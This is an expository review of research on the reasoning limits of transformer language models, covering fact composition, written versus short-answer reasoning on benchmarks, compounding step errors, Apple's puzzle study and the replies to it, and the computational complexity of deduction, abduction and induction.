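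Balesni and colleagues trained larger pretrained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training also included questions that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered with and without written steps. For another 243 pairs, the training included only the separate facts.

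The models learned the separate facts and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers forced facts of the first kind into lower layers and facts of the second kind into higher ones, so that each pair was stored in the right order. Accuracy still stayed close to chance, so storing facts in the wrong order can't fully explain the failure. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity internally didn't help either.

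The models could combine two new facts that had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. So the failure to combine two new facts from separate documents doesn't mean that these models are incapable of two-hop reasoning. It may have more to do with how a short period of extra training stores new facts, though the experiments don't establish this.

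### Short answers and written reasoning on benchmarks

Standard benchmarks give a broader comparison, but with less control over what a model has seen before. Kurtulush tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B on five of these benchmarks. In one condition, the models had to answer within 32 tokens on most tasks, 64 on the harder mathematics and 256 on programming. In the other, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

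| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 32B, short answer | Qwen 2.5 32B, written reasoning | Change across the three models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.9% | 93.8% | +53.9 to +68.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.9% | 87.3% | +55.4 to +67.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.2% | 85.4% | −28.7 to +23.2 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 82.0% | 84.4% | +2.4 to +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 94.5% | 95.2% | 0.0 to +3.3 |

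Written reasoning helped greatly in mathematics and very little on MMLU or ARC-Challenge. In a larger review that Kurtulush cites, Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 95% of the gain on MMLU coming from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Kurtulush also sorted the GSM8K problems by their number of calculation steps. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

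| Calculation steps | Problems | Short answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 or 3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Short answers became much less accurate after three steps, while accuracy with written reasoning fell by only a few points. On MATH, the accuracy of short answers fell more evenly, from 45.5% to 15.4%. A similar breakdown for HumanEval is harder to trust, because its figures for answers without reasoning imply an overall score of about 16%, whereas Kurtulush reports 62.2% for the same model and condition.

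The gap might arise because models have memorised the answers to familiar mathematics problems, or worked solutions that they need space to write out. Kurtulush tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the calculation steps. The advantage of written reasoning stayed between 59.8 and 65.4 points in all three models, so memorising particular problems can't explain most of the gap.

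The same check doesn't help with MMLU and ARC-Challenge, whose questions are widely available online and were probably in the training data, so the models may have recognised some of them. Scores on ARC-Challenge were also already 82% to 95% with short answers, so written reasoning could not raise them much. The small gains there are therefore weak evidence that the questions need little serial computation.

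The labels for the tasks are uncertain too. Kurtulush assigned a type of computation to each benchmark and asked another model, Gemma 2 27B, to classify individual questions. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.293, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, well below the planned target of 0.7. This low agreement isn't evidence that the answers were marked incorrectly.

These results are better evidence of what the three models had learned to do in a few passes than of how depth limits what their architecture can express. Kurtulush classes the mathematics benchmarks as P-complete, but that label describes problems that can grow without limit. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps according to its creators, and the models have 28, 32 and 64 layers. Each step may take several layers, and a problem with more steps also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The written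 condition also gave the models far more computation in total, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

Larger and newer models can do a lot without written steps, but their abilities are uneven. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, made 13 models answer immediately, with written reasoning switched off. Given ten solved examples without working, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. It got almost no calculations with five to seven nested operations right. Multiplying two numbers is in TC0, whereas each nested operation depends on the results of those inside it, so we would expect this pattern if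 serial steps were the difficulty. Results from one model on two tasks can't rule out other explanations, such as how often each type of problem appeared in training.

Filler tokens improved the results of many of the models, by up to 13 percentage points. Earlier experiments had suggested that language models need special training to benefit from filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with showing in 2025 that recent frontier models can benefit without that training, even when the extra text only repeats the question.

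It isn't clear how much of this benefit comes from extra computation. Filler made of number sequences, such as the digits of pi, made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no examples, but better when it had ten. With no examples, some filler helped even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented its tokens from attending to the question. Computation at those tokens couldn't have used the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model attended.

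The result was different when the model had to count the variables in a piece of code. On this task, a list of animal names helped a lot, but a list of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. From layer 15 onwards, the vectors at the animal names contained more information about the right answer than those at the Fibonacci numbers. This suggests that the model did some useful computation at the animal names, although the information could have been there without affecting the answer. Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better produced no benefit that lasted into testing.

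Measuring how fast this ability grows is hard because newer models tend to write more, even when nobody asks them to reason. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compares models on true-or-false logic questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models from December 2023 usually wrote just "True" or "False", while those from 2024 wrote about a hundred times as many tokens. Better scores from the later models may therefore come from written steps.

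*Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-hop questions, has a similar problem. When Anthropic's models were told to answer directly, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 52.0% (Claude Opus 4) to 54.4% (Opus 4.1) and 62.0% (Opus 4.5), but their answers also seem to have become longer, averaging 112, 196 and 332 tokens. On open-ended questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 22.5% to 19.3% and then 10.2%, perhaps partly because the scoring failed to match longer answers.

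Kurtulush tested two Qwen 2.5 models under the same strict limit, which gives the clearest comparison within one family. The larger model, with four to five times as many parameters, got 39.9% of the GSM8K problems right with short answers, and the smaller got 23.1%. Because the models differ in size but belong to the same generation, their scores don't show how fast models improve over time. A rate calculated from the Claude scores would partly measure how much more each new model writes.

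## Why long written reasoning still fails

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out very long computations, but it can make a mistake at any step. Trained models often fail at long tasks even when each step is easy for them and they have room to write a correct chain. Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from the architecture, the training or the tests themselves.

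### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and k steps right with probability p^k. Setting p^k equal to a target success rate s and solving for k gives the longest task that the model can do at that rate:

k = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 95% success |
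|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this kind of argument against language models in a March 2023 debate, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models produce each token from the ones before it.) *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. For the 50% length to double from one step to two, then to four, eight and sixteen, accuracy per step only has to rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92% and 96%. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

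Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. A model can reread what it wrote, notice a mistake and redo the step, as Mirtaheri and colleagues' route-finding models did when backtracking from wrong turns. If a model errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Errors also aren't independent, which can make long tasks harder than the formula predicts.

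### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. By the formula, a model with about 95% accuracy per step would do about as well, so the later steps must have been harder than the first.

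To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to its running total, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose, in large models as well as small ones. They call this effect self-conditioning. Training to predict the next token teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

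The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to favor correct answers over likely ones. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may also explain the result by making each new answer depend less on those turns. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason at length, but asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

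The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the models they tried managed more than six, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Numbers added | Error rate per step implied by p^k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
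| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Adding many numbers is in TC0, so the task doesn't strictly require serial steps. Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025, and they describe their results as observations about current models that further training might change, not as inherent properties of transformers.

### Apple's puzzles

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

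- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
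- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. The study mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. On hard ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Supplying an algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

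The p^k formula alone would produce much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. For a model that solves seven disks 80% of the time, a constant error rate gives:

| Disks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | 3% |

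DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts and never solved the nine-disk puzzle. The formula predicts a success rate of about 3% for nine disks, so 25 failures in a row would not be surprising.

A constant error rate per move can't explain all of these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th move with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training. If so, performance depends on familiarity with the puzzle as well as the number of steps.

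*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers had counted models as failing in these cases. The researchers have since removed these cases. The correction doesn't affect their main result for this puzzle, because most models were already failing with three pairs.

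Lawsen also argued that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers are too long. In one informal rerun, a model cut its list of moves short, writing that it did so to keep the answer from getting too long. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, but the reported collapse came before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models stop early even when they have room to continue. Shojaee and colleagues answer that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, when the model still had plenty of tokens left.

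In a rerun, DeepSeek-R1 always picked the most probable token and failed at eight disks instead of nine, so random picks didn't cause the collapse. Compounding errors still could have, because the most probable token can be wrong too.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though the test was small. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Writing the program tests whether a model knows the procedure, while listing the moves tests whether it can carry the procedure out. Sinha and colleagues make the same distinction when interpreting the Apple results, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before making a mistake.

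The experiment with supplied algorithms fits this reading for the Tower of Hanoi. It is weaker evidence for Checker Jumping because the supplied pseudocode was a trial-and-error search with backtracking, which could take many more steps to follow than the solution has moves.

All the models in the Apple study came out before the middle of 2025. GPT-5, a slightly later model, could sustain much longer sequences when adding more than 2,000 numbers. But addition is a simpler task, so we can't infer from it how GPT-5 would do on these puzzles.

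### The argument from running time

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that no language model can reliably carry out tasks above a certain complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. For a prompt of N tokens and vectors of length d, a model performs on the order of N² · d operations, whatever the prompt asks.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems need more operations than that.
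3. A model whose prompt contains a task that takes n³ operations or more, where n is smaller than N, will therefore get it wrong or be right only by accident.
4. A second model can't reliably check the answer, because checking can be just as hard. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every other route, one would have to examine about 6 × 10^16 routes.

The work in a single pass doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question, so the first step is correct on that point. But the formula greatly underestimates the work for short prompts. Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion operations for a 17-token prompt on a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas 17² · d is only about a million if d, the number of entries in each vector, is a few thousand. For short prompts, most of the work comes from multiplying by the model's weights, which the formula leaves out.

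The third step fails on one of the paper's own examples, matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ operations, but the prompt has to contain all 2n² numbers, so its length N is at least 2n². N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard problems exist at each level, but it doesn't show that a particular task is one of them.

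The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. Its proof uses a diagonal argument to construct a problem where every faster method gets at least one input wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges care in drawing practical conclusions from diagonal arguments in computability theory, and the same care is appropriate here.

Written reasoning weakens the argument further, because the total computation grows with the length of the chain. Le and colleagues even use the same theorem to prove that longer chains can solve more problems. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they present this as an intuition that needs more work. They argue that each pass is still limited, but a long computation can consist of steps that each fit into one pass. They also argue that real token budgets are too small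 for many tasks. This is true of tasks that need exponentially many steps, such as listing every string of k symbols, but an ordinary computer runs out of time on those too.

### Accuracy below 50% after 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make a more careful case for an architectural limit. In their main test, a model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. They tested twelve models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles that needed up to 60 swaps, and recorded the number of swaps at which accuracy with written reasoning fell below 50%. They call this number the deterministic horizon, and it ranged from 19 to 31. These are results for some of the models on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps:

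| Model | Written reasoning | Told the smallest number of swaps | With a solver program | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 29.8% | 85.2% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% | 29 |

Across all twelve models, accuracy on these puzzles was 17% to 42% with written reasoning and 76% to 94% with the solver. Encouraging models to reason for longer added about one percentage point.

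Guo and colleagues replace the constant error rate in the p^k formula with one that rises as the chain gets longer. For GPT-4o, their fitted values are

error rate at step i = 0.02 + 0.001 · i

chance of k correct steps ≤ exp(−0.02k − 0.0005k(k + 1))

The second formula gives a 50% chance of success at 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, the chance wouldn't fall that low until 34 steps. Because the researchers fitted these values to GPT-4o's accuracy, the good match isn't an independent test of the explanation.

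Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which spreads over more positions as the text grows and so picks out the current state less sharply. They argue that if the models merely lacked practice, training on good examples should help a lot. They predicted that this training would raise accuracy by less than 3 points if the limit was architectural and by at least 5 if it wasn't, though they chose these thresholds themselves. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

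This is weak evidence for an architectural ceiling. The training experiment used one small model and only examples of efficient solutions, which gave the model little practice in recovering from mistakes. The horizon also rises with model size, from 19 or 20 swaps in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 in those with 70 or 72 billion. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their measured horizons are lower limits.

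The link to attention is also uncertain. Recording the order of 16 items takes about 44 bits, and the researchers derive a capacity limit for attention of about 18,000 bits, using estimated dimensions for GPT-4o. They conclude that total capacity isn't the problem. In the models whose attention they could measure, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out. But they estimate that this spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they didn't measure the other component that would have to explain the rest. They also found that an error at one step makes another more likely at the next. Self-conditioning may therefore contribute to the rise, and reasoning models can avoid it on at least one task.

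A simple method solves these puzzles: find two neighbours in the wrong order, swap them, write out the new list and repeat. Each swap depends only on the most recent list, so swap 30 is no harder than swap 3. In theory, a transformer that writes out its steps can express this method for far more than 31 swaps. The horizon is therefore better evidence about how reliable these models are than about what their architecture can represent.

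### Letting a program do the steps

A model with a suitable program doesn't have to produce the intermediate states itself, so errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy with an exact solver for the puzzles fell only from 94% on the shortest to 82% on the longest. The remaining failures came from passing information between the model and the solver, such as copying or formatting it wrongly. Because the solver was exact, these results show the most that a tool could add. On tasks drawn from software repair, web navigation and database queries, tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 from 21–36% to 84–93%.

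Many real tasks are harder to hand over to external tools. Sinha and colleagues point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy to write as a program, and that a model must still execute reliably to choose and call the right tools over a long task.

An opinion piece in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, defends Sikka and Sikka on similar grounds. It accepts that models can run code, but argues that a model must first decide when to do so, and that one which can't recognise its own limits may not. This is a reasonable worry about deployed systems, but the running-time argument doesn't support it, because recognising that multiplying two large matrices calls for a program takes much less computation than doing the multiplication. For some tasks, developers can also make that decision for the model. Guo and colleagues found that the solver outperformed written reasoning at every puzzle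 length, so a system could always use it for such puzzles. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one alone, and mention combining models with other software as a possible remedy.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study how models reason, not how often a whole system gets the right answer. Their results are therefore not predictions about systems that can run code.

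### When a written proof makes things worse

A model sometimes learns to write steps that are a poor way to reach the answer. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan studied this in *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), using more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "if". A program generated a step-by-step proof of whether each statement was true or false.

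The researchers trained some models to write the proof before answering and others to answer directly. In training, the models saw only statements with proofs up to the median length, and the test used longer ones. Four sets of statements differed in breadth (how many distinct statements of a given size they contain) and depth (how many steps the proofs take):

| Set | Breadth | Depth | What usually did better on longer proofs |
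|---|---|---|---|
| All types of statement | Highest | Lower | Writing the proof |
| Only "if … then" statements | High | Lower | Writing the proof |
| Checking whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Lowest | Higher | Answering directly |
| Whether a number of pigeons can fit into fewer holes without sharing | Low | Highest | Answering directly, by up to 50 points |

The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, is named for the shapes of the tasks, which can be broad like a boule (a round loaf) or long and thin like a baguette. On the whole, the models that wrote proofs made fewer mistakes in judging statements true or false, but they sometimes never finished writing. The summary suggests that long traces also dilute the information the model needs. The researchers base this idea on a simpler task and don't claim that it fully explains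 the results for logic.

The better results from direct answers don't mean that those models did more serial reasoning. Attention can search a list for an item in one pass, and checking whether the pigeons fit can be much faster than writing the kind of proof used here, which can be exponentially long. The direct models may also have relied on statistical shortcuts. All the proofs came from one fixed search method and included its dead ends, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that learn which steps to write through reinforcement learning.

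### Separating architecture from training

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the wider research and sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to the models and affect many tasks, application-specific failures are confined to one field, and robustness failures appear when small changes in wording change the result.

The survey attributes the failures it calls "fundamental" to training as well as architecture. The two architectural causes it lists are attention that spreads too widely on complex tasks and a restriction that lets each position use only earlier text, which can make a model sensitive to the order of information. The causes in training include the goal of predicting the next token, human errors in the training text, and biased feedback from human raters. The survey also reports that old information disrupts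 the retrieval of newer updates much more in models than in people. This could matter in long chains of reasoning, which often record many successive versions of the same state.

One way to separate the two kinds of cause is to keep the architecture the same and change the training or the way the model is used. If the failure disappears, the architecture alone didn't make it inevitable. Self-conditioning, for example, disappeared in Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. A failure that persists is harder to interpret, because a different training method might still remove it. The deterministic horizon persisted after one attempt at training, on one 8-billion-parameter model.

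## How deduction, induction and abduction differ as computations

Most of the theorems and experiments so far concern deduction or exact calculation, where each question has one right answer. In induction and abduction, several answers often fit the evidence, so a computational definition of either must also specify what makes one answer better than another. The table below adapts the formal definitions in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of reasoning in language models. Premises entail a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true.

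| Inference | Input | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Premises and a claim | Yes or no | "Yes" exactly when the premises entail the claim |
| Abduction | Background knowledge, an observation and possible hypotheses | One or more hypotheses | With the background knowledge, they entail the observation, and they are the most probable that do |
| Induction | Examples and a set of possible rules | A rule | It fits the examples and is the simplest that does |

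### Deduction

The cost of deduction depends on the logic. It is relatively low for Horn rules, which have any number of conditions and at most one conclusion. Suppose we know that it has rained all week and that the bridge is closed, and we have three rules:

- If it has rained all week, the river is high.
- If the river is high, the ferry isn't running.
- If the ferry isn't running and the bridge is closed, the island is cut off.

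A program can find out whether the island is cut off by going through the rules repeatedly, adding the conclusion of any rule whose conditions it already has. The first round adds that the river is high, the second that the ferry isn't running, and the third that the island is cut off. The program stops when a round adds nothing new, so with n statements it needs at most about n rounds. The problem is therefore in P, and it is also P-complete.

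Ordinary propositional logic also allows rules such as "if the river is high, the ferry isn't running or the bridge is closed". This rule doesn't establish either conclusion on its own, so the program has to consider several cases, which multiply as such rules combine. Thirty statements that can each be true or false give 2^30 possible situations, or about a billion. If the claim doesn't follow from the premises, a single situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false proves that it doesn't. If the claim does follow, there may be no short proof. Propositional entailment is complete for coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof. NP is the corresponding class for "yes" answers.

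First-order logic adds "every" and "some", so a few premises can describe infinitely many things. A program can list all possible proofs, shortest first, and will eventually reach a proof of the claim if it follows from the premises, but the search may never end if it doesn't. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every claim whether it follows, and logicians therefore call first-order entailment semi-decidable. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) calls deduction deterministic, unlike induction and abduction. This is true even in first-order logic, since a claim either follows or doesn't, whether or not a program can find out.

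### Abduction as a search

Suppose a lamp is dark. The possible faults are a broken bulb, a blown fuse and a power cut, and any of them would make the lamp dark. A power cut would also stop the electric clock, but the clock is running.

*New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (Zanuttini, 2011) defines an explanation as a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the background knowledge and, together with it, entails the observation. An explanation is best if no proper subset of it is also an explanation.

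| Faults assumed | Consistent with what we know? | Would the lamp be dark? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Not necessarily | Not an explanation |
| Bulb | Yes | Yes | Best explanation |
| Fuse | Yes | Yes | Best explanation |
| Bulb and fuse | Yes | Yes | Explanation with an unnecessary part |
| Power cut, with or without other faults | No | Yes | Not an explanation |

Logic alone leaves two best explanations. To choose between them, we would need further information, such as how often bulbs break and fuses blow.

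With n possible faults there are 2^n combinations, and testing each one involves deduction. In 1995 Eiter and Gottlob proved that, in propositional logic, deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some candidate passes an easy check. At the second level, the check itself can cover exponentially many situations. For the lamp, this means deciding whether some consistent set of faults leaves the lamp dark in every situation where those faults and the background knowledge hold. Most theorists believe the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, and if they are, abduction is harder than deduction in propositional logic.

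Abduction is at least as hard as deduction from the same kind of background knowledge. If the list of possible hypotheses is empty, the only question left is whether the background knowledge, if consistent, entails the observation by itself. How much harder abduction is depends on the form of the knowledge. Zanuttini's results and the earlier ones he collects include these cases, all for simple observations such as a single fact:

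| Background knowledge | Deduction | Deciding whether an explanation exists |
|---|---|---|
| Any propositional statements | coNP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Horn rules | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Horn rules that all have a conclusion | P-complete | In P |
| A list of alternative cases that may leave some facts open | In P | NP-complete |
| Equations about whether sums are odd or even | In P | In P |

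A Horn rule without a conclusion means that certain things can't all be true, such as a power cut and a running clock. If every rule has a conclusion, no set of faults can lead to a contradiction, so a program can start by assuming all the faults at once. If the observation still doesn't follow, there is no explanation. If it does follow, the program checks the faults one at a time and drops each one if the observation still follows without it. This always leaves a best explanation, though the order of the faults can affect which one. When some rules have no conclusion, assuming every fault may produce a contradiction, and the program has to search for a combination that doesn't.

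For Horn rules that all have a conclusion, finding one best explanation is in P, but deciding whether a given hypothesis belongs to any best explanation is NP-complete (a 1990 result cited in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, 2010). So a program could quickly diagnose a faulty engine but be unable to tell, in a reasonable time, whether the fuel pump might be part of another best diagnosis.

In *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions*, Creignou, Schmidt and Thomas (2009) classified the complexity of abduction by which connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", the knowledge base may contain. Depending on the connectives allowed, abduction stays at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, becomes NP-complete, or becomes solvable in polynomial time.

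### Induction and the number game

In the number game from cognitive science, one player thinks of a rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives examples of numbers that satisfy it. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. The rule might be "powers of two", which covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), or "even numbers", which covers 50. It might also pick out any other set that contains the four examples. There are 2^96 such sets, or about 8 × 10^28, and exactly half of them contain 32. The examples alone therefore don't determine whether 32 satisfies the rule.

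The sizes of the sets give some guidance. Assume that the player picks each example at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule, and may pick the same number twice. Each of the four examples then has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", so the likelihood ratio is

(1/6)^4 ÷ (1/50)^4 = (50/6)^4 ≈ 4,800

One example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by only about 8 to 1, but four favour it by about 4,800 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", all four examples would be unlikely to be powers of two.

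But the likelihood also favours some absurd rules. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so it beats "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. "Only 2, 8, 16 and 64" beats it by about 5 to 1. We reject these rules because they seemed implausible before we saw any examples. Bayesian statistics represents this judgement as a prior probability and multiplies it by the likelihood. Here is the calculation for three rules, with made-up priors that greatly favour "even numbers":

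| Rule | Numbers covered | Relative prior | Likelihood of the examples | Relative weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 | 1 in 1,296 | 1 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 100 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 0.021 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.001 | 1 in 625 | 0.002 |

To find the probability that another number satisfies the rule, we add up the weights of the candidate rules that include it and divide by the total weight of all the candidates. If these were the only possible rules, the probability would be 99.8% for 32 and about 2% for 10.

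The result also depends on how we think the examples arose. Suppose the player had instead picked numbers at random from 1 to 100 and said whether each one satisfied the rule, and these four all did. Both "powers of two" and "even numbers" predict those four answers with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and "even numbers" is still favored 100 to 1, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

### Simplicity as a prior

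Priors often favour rules with short descriptions. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* defines inductive reasoning using a measure of rule complexity, and shows that if this measure is −log p(h), where p(h) is the prior probability of rule h, the best rule is also the most probable. With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of description halves a rule's prior. Ten extra bits divide it by 1,024, which is close to the penalty for "except 32" in the table.

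The length of a description depends on the language. If a language had a short word for "power of two other than 32", the absurd rule would be the simpler one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed using computer programs as descriptions. His ideal method gives every program that produces the observed data a weight of 2^(−length) and combines the programs' predictions in proportion to those weights. With enough data, the choice of general-purpose programming language matters little, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, set by the fixed length of a translator between the two.

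No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because the method requires determining which programs eventually produce the data and which run forever without doing so. No program can determine this in every case.

Restricting the possible rules can make the search computable, but it may still be hard. One example is the search for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that recognises a regular language. An automaton that correctly classifies a given set of strings labelled "accept" or "reject" is easy to build by giving each string its own path through the states, but it only stores the examples. An automaton with fewer states must process many strings in the same way, so it is more likely to capture a general rule.

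E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with the examples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Checking a candidate only requires running it on the examples, but with ten states and two symbols, there are 10^20 ways to connect the states. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an automaton whose size is at most some fixed power of the smallest possible size.

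### When new evidence overturns a conclusion

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, compares the three kinds of inference on several logical properties, including monotonicity. A kind of inference is monotonic if adding premises never overturns a conclusion. Deduction is monotonic, so a program can store each conclusion and build on it without having to retract it later.

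Induction and abduction are non-monotonic, which means that new evidence can overturn their conclusions. If a blown fuse would have cut power to both the lamp and the radio, hearing the radio play rules out the fuse as an explanation. In the number game, "powers of two" has about 98% of the total weight after four examples, but drops to zero if the fifth example is 10. A program has to record what each conclusion depends on or start again when new evidence arrives. When a model corrects itself in a chain of thought, the old conclusion stays in its context and may interfere with the new one, given what Song and colleagues report about outdated information.

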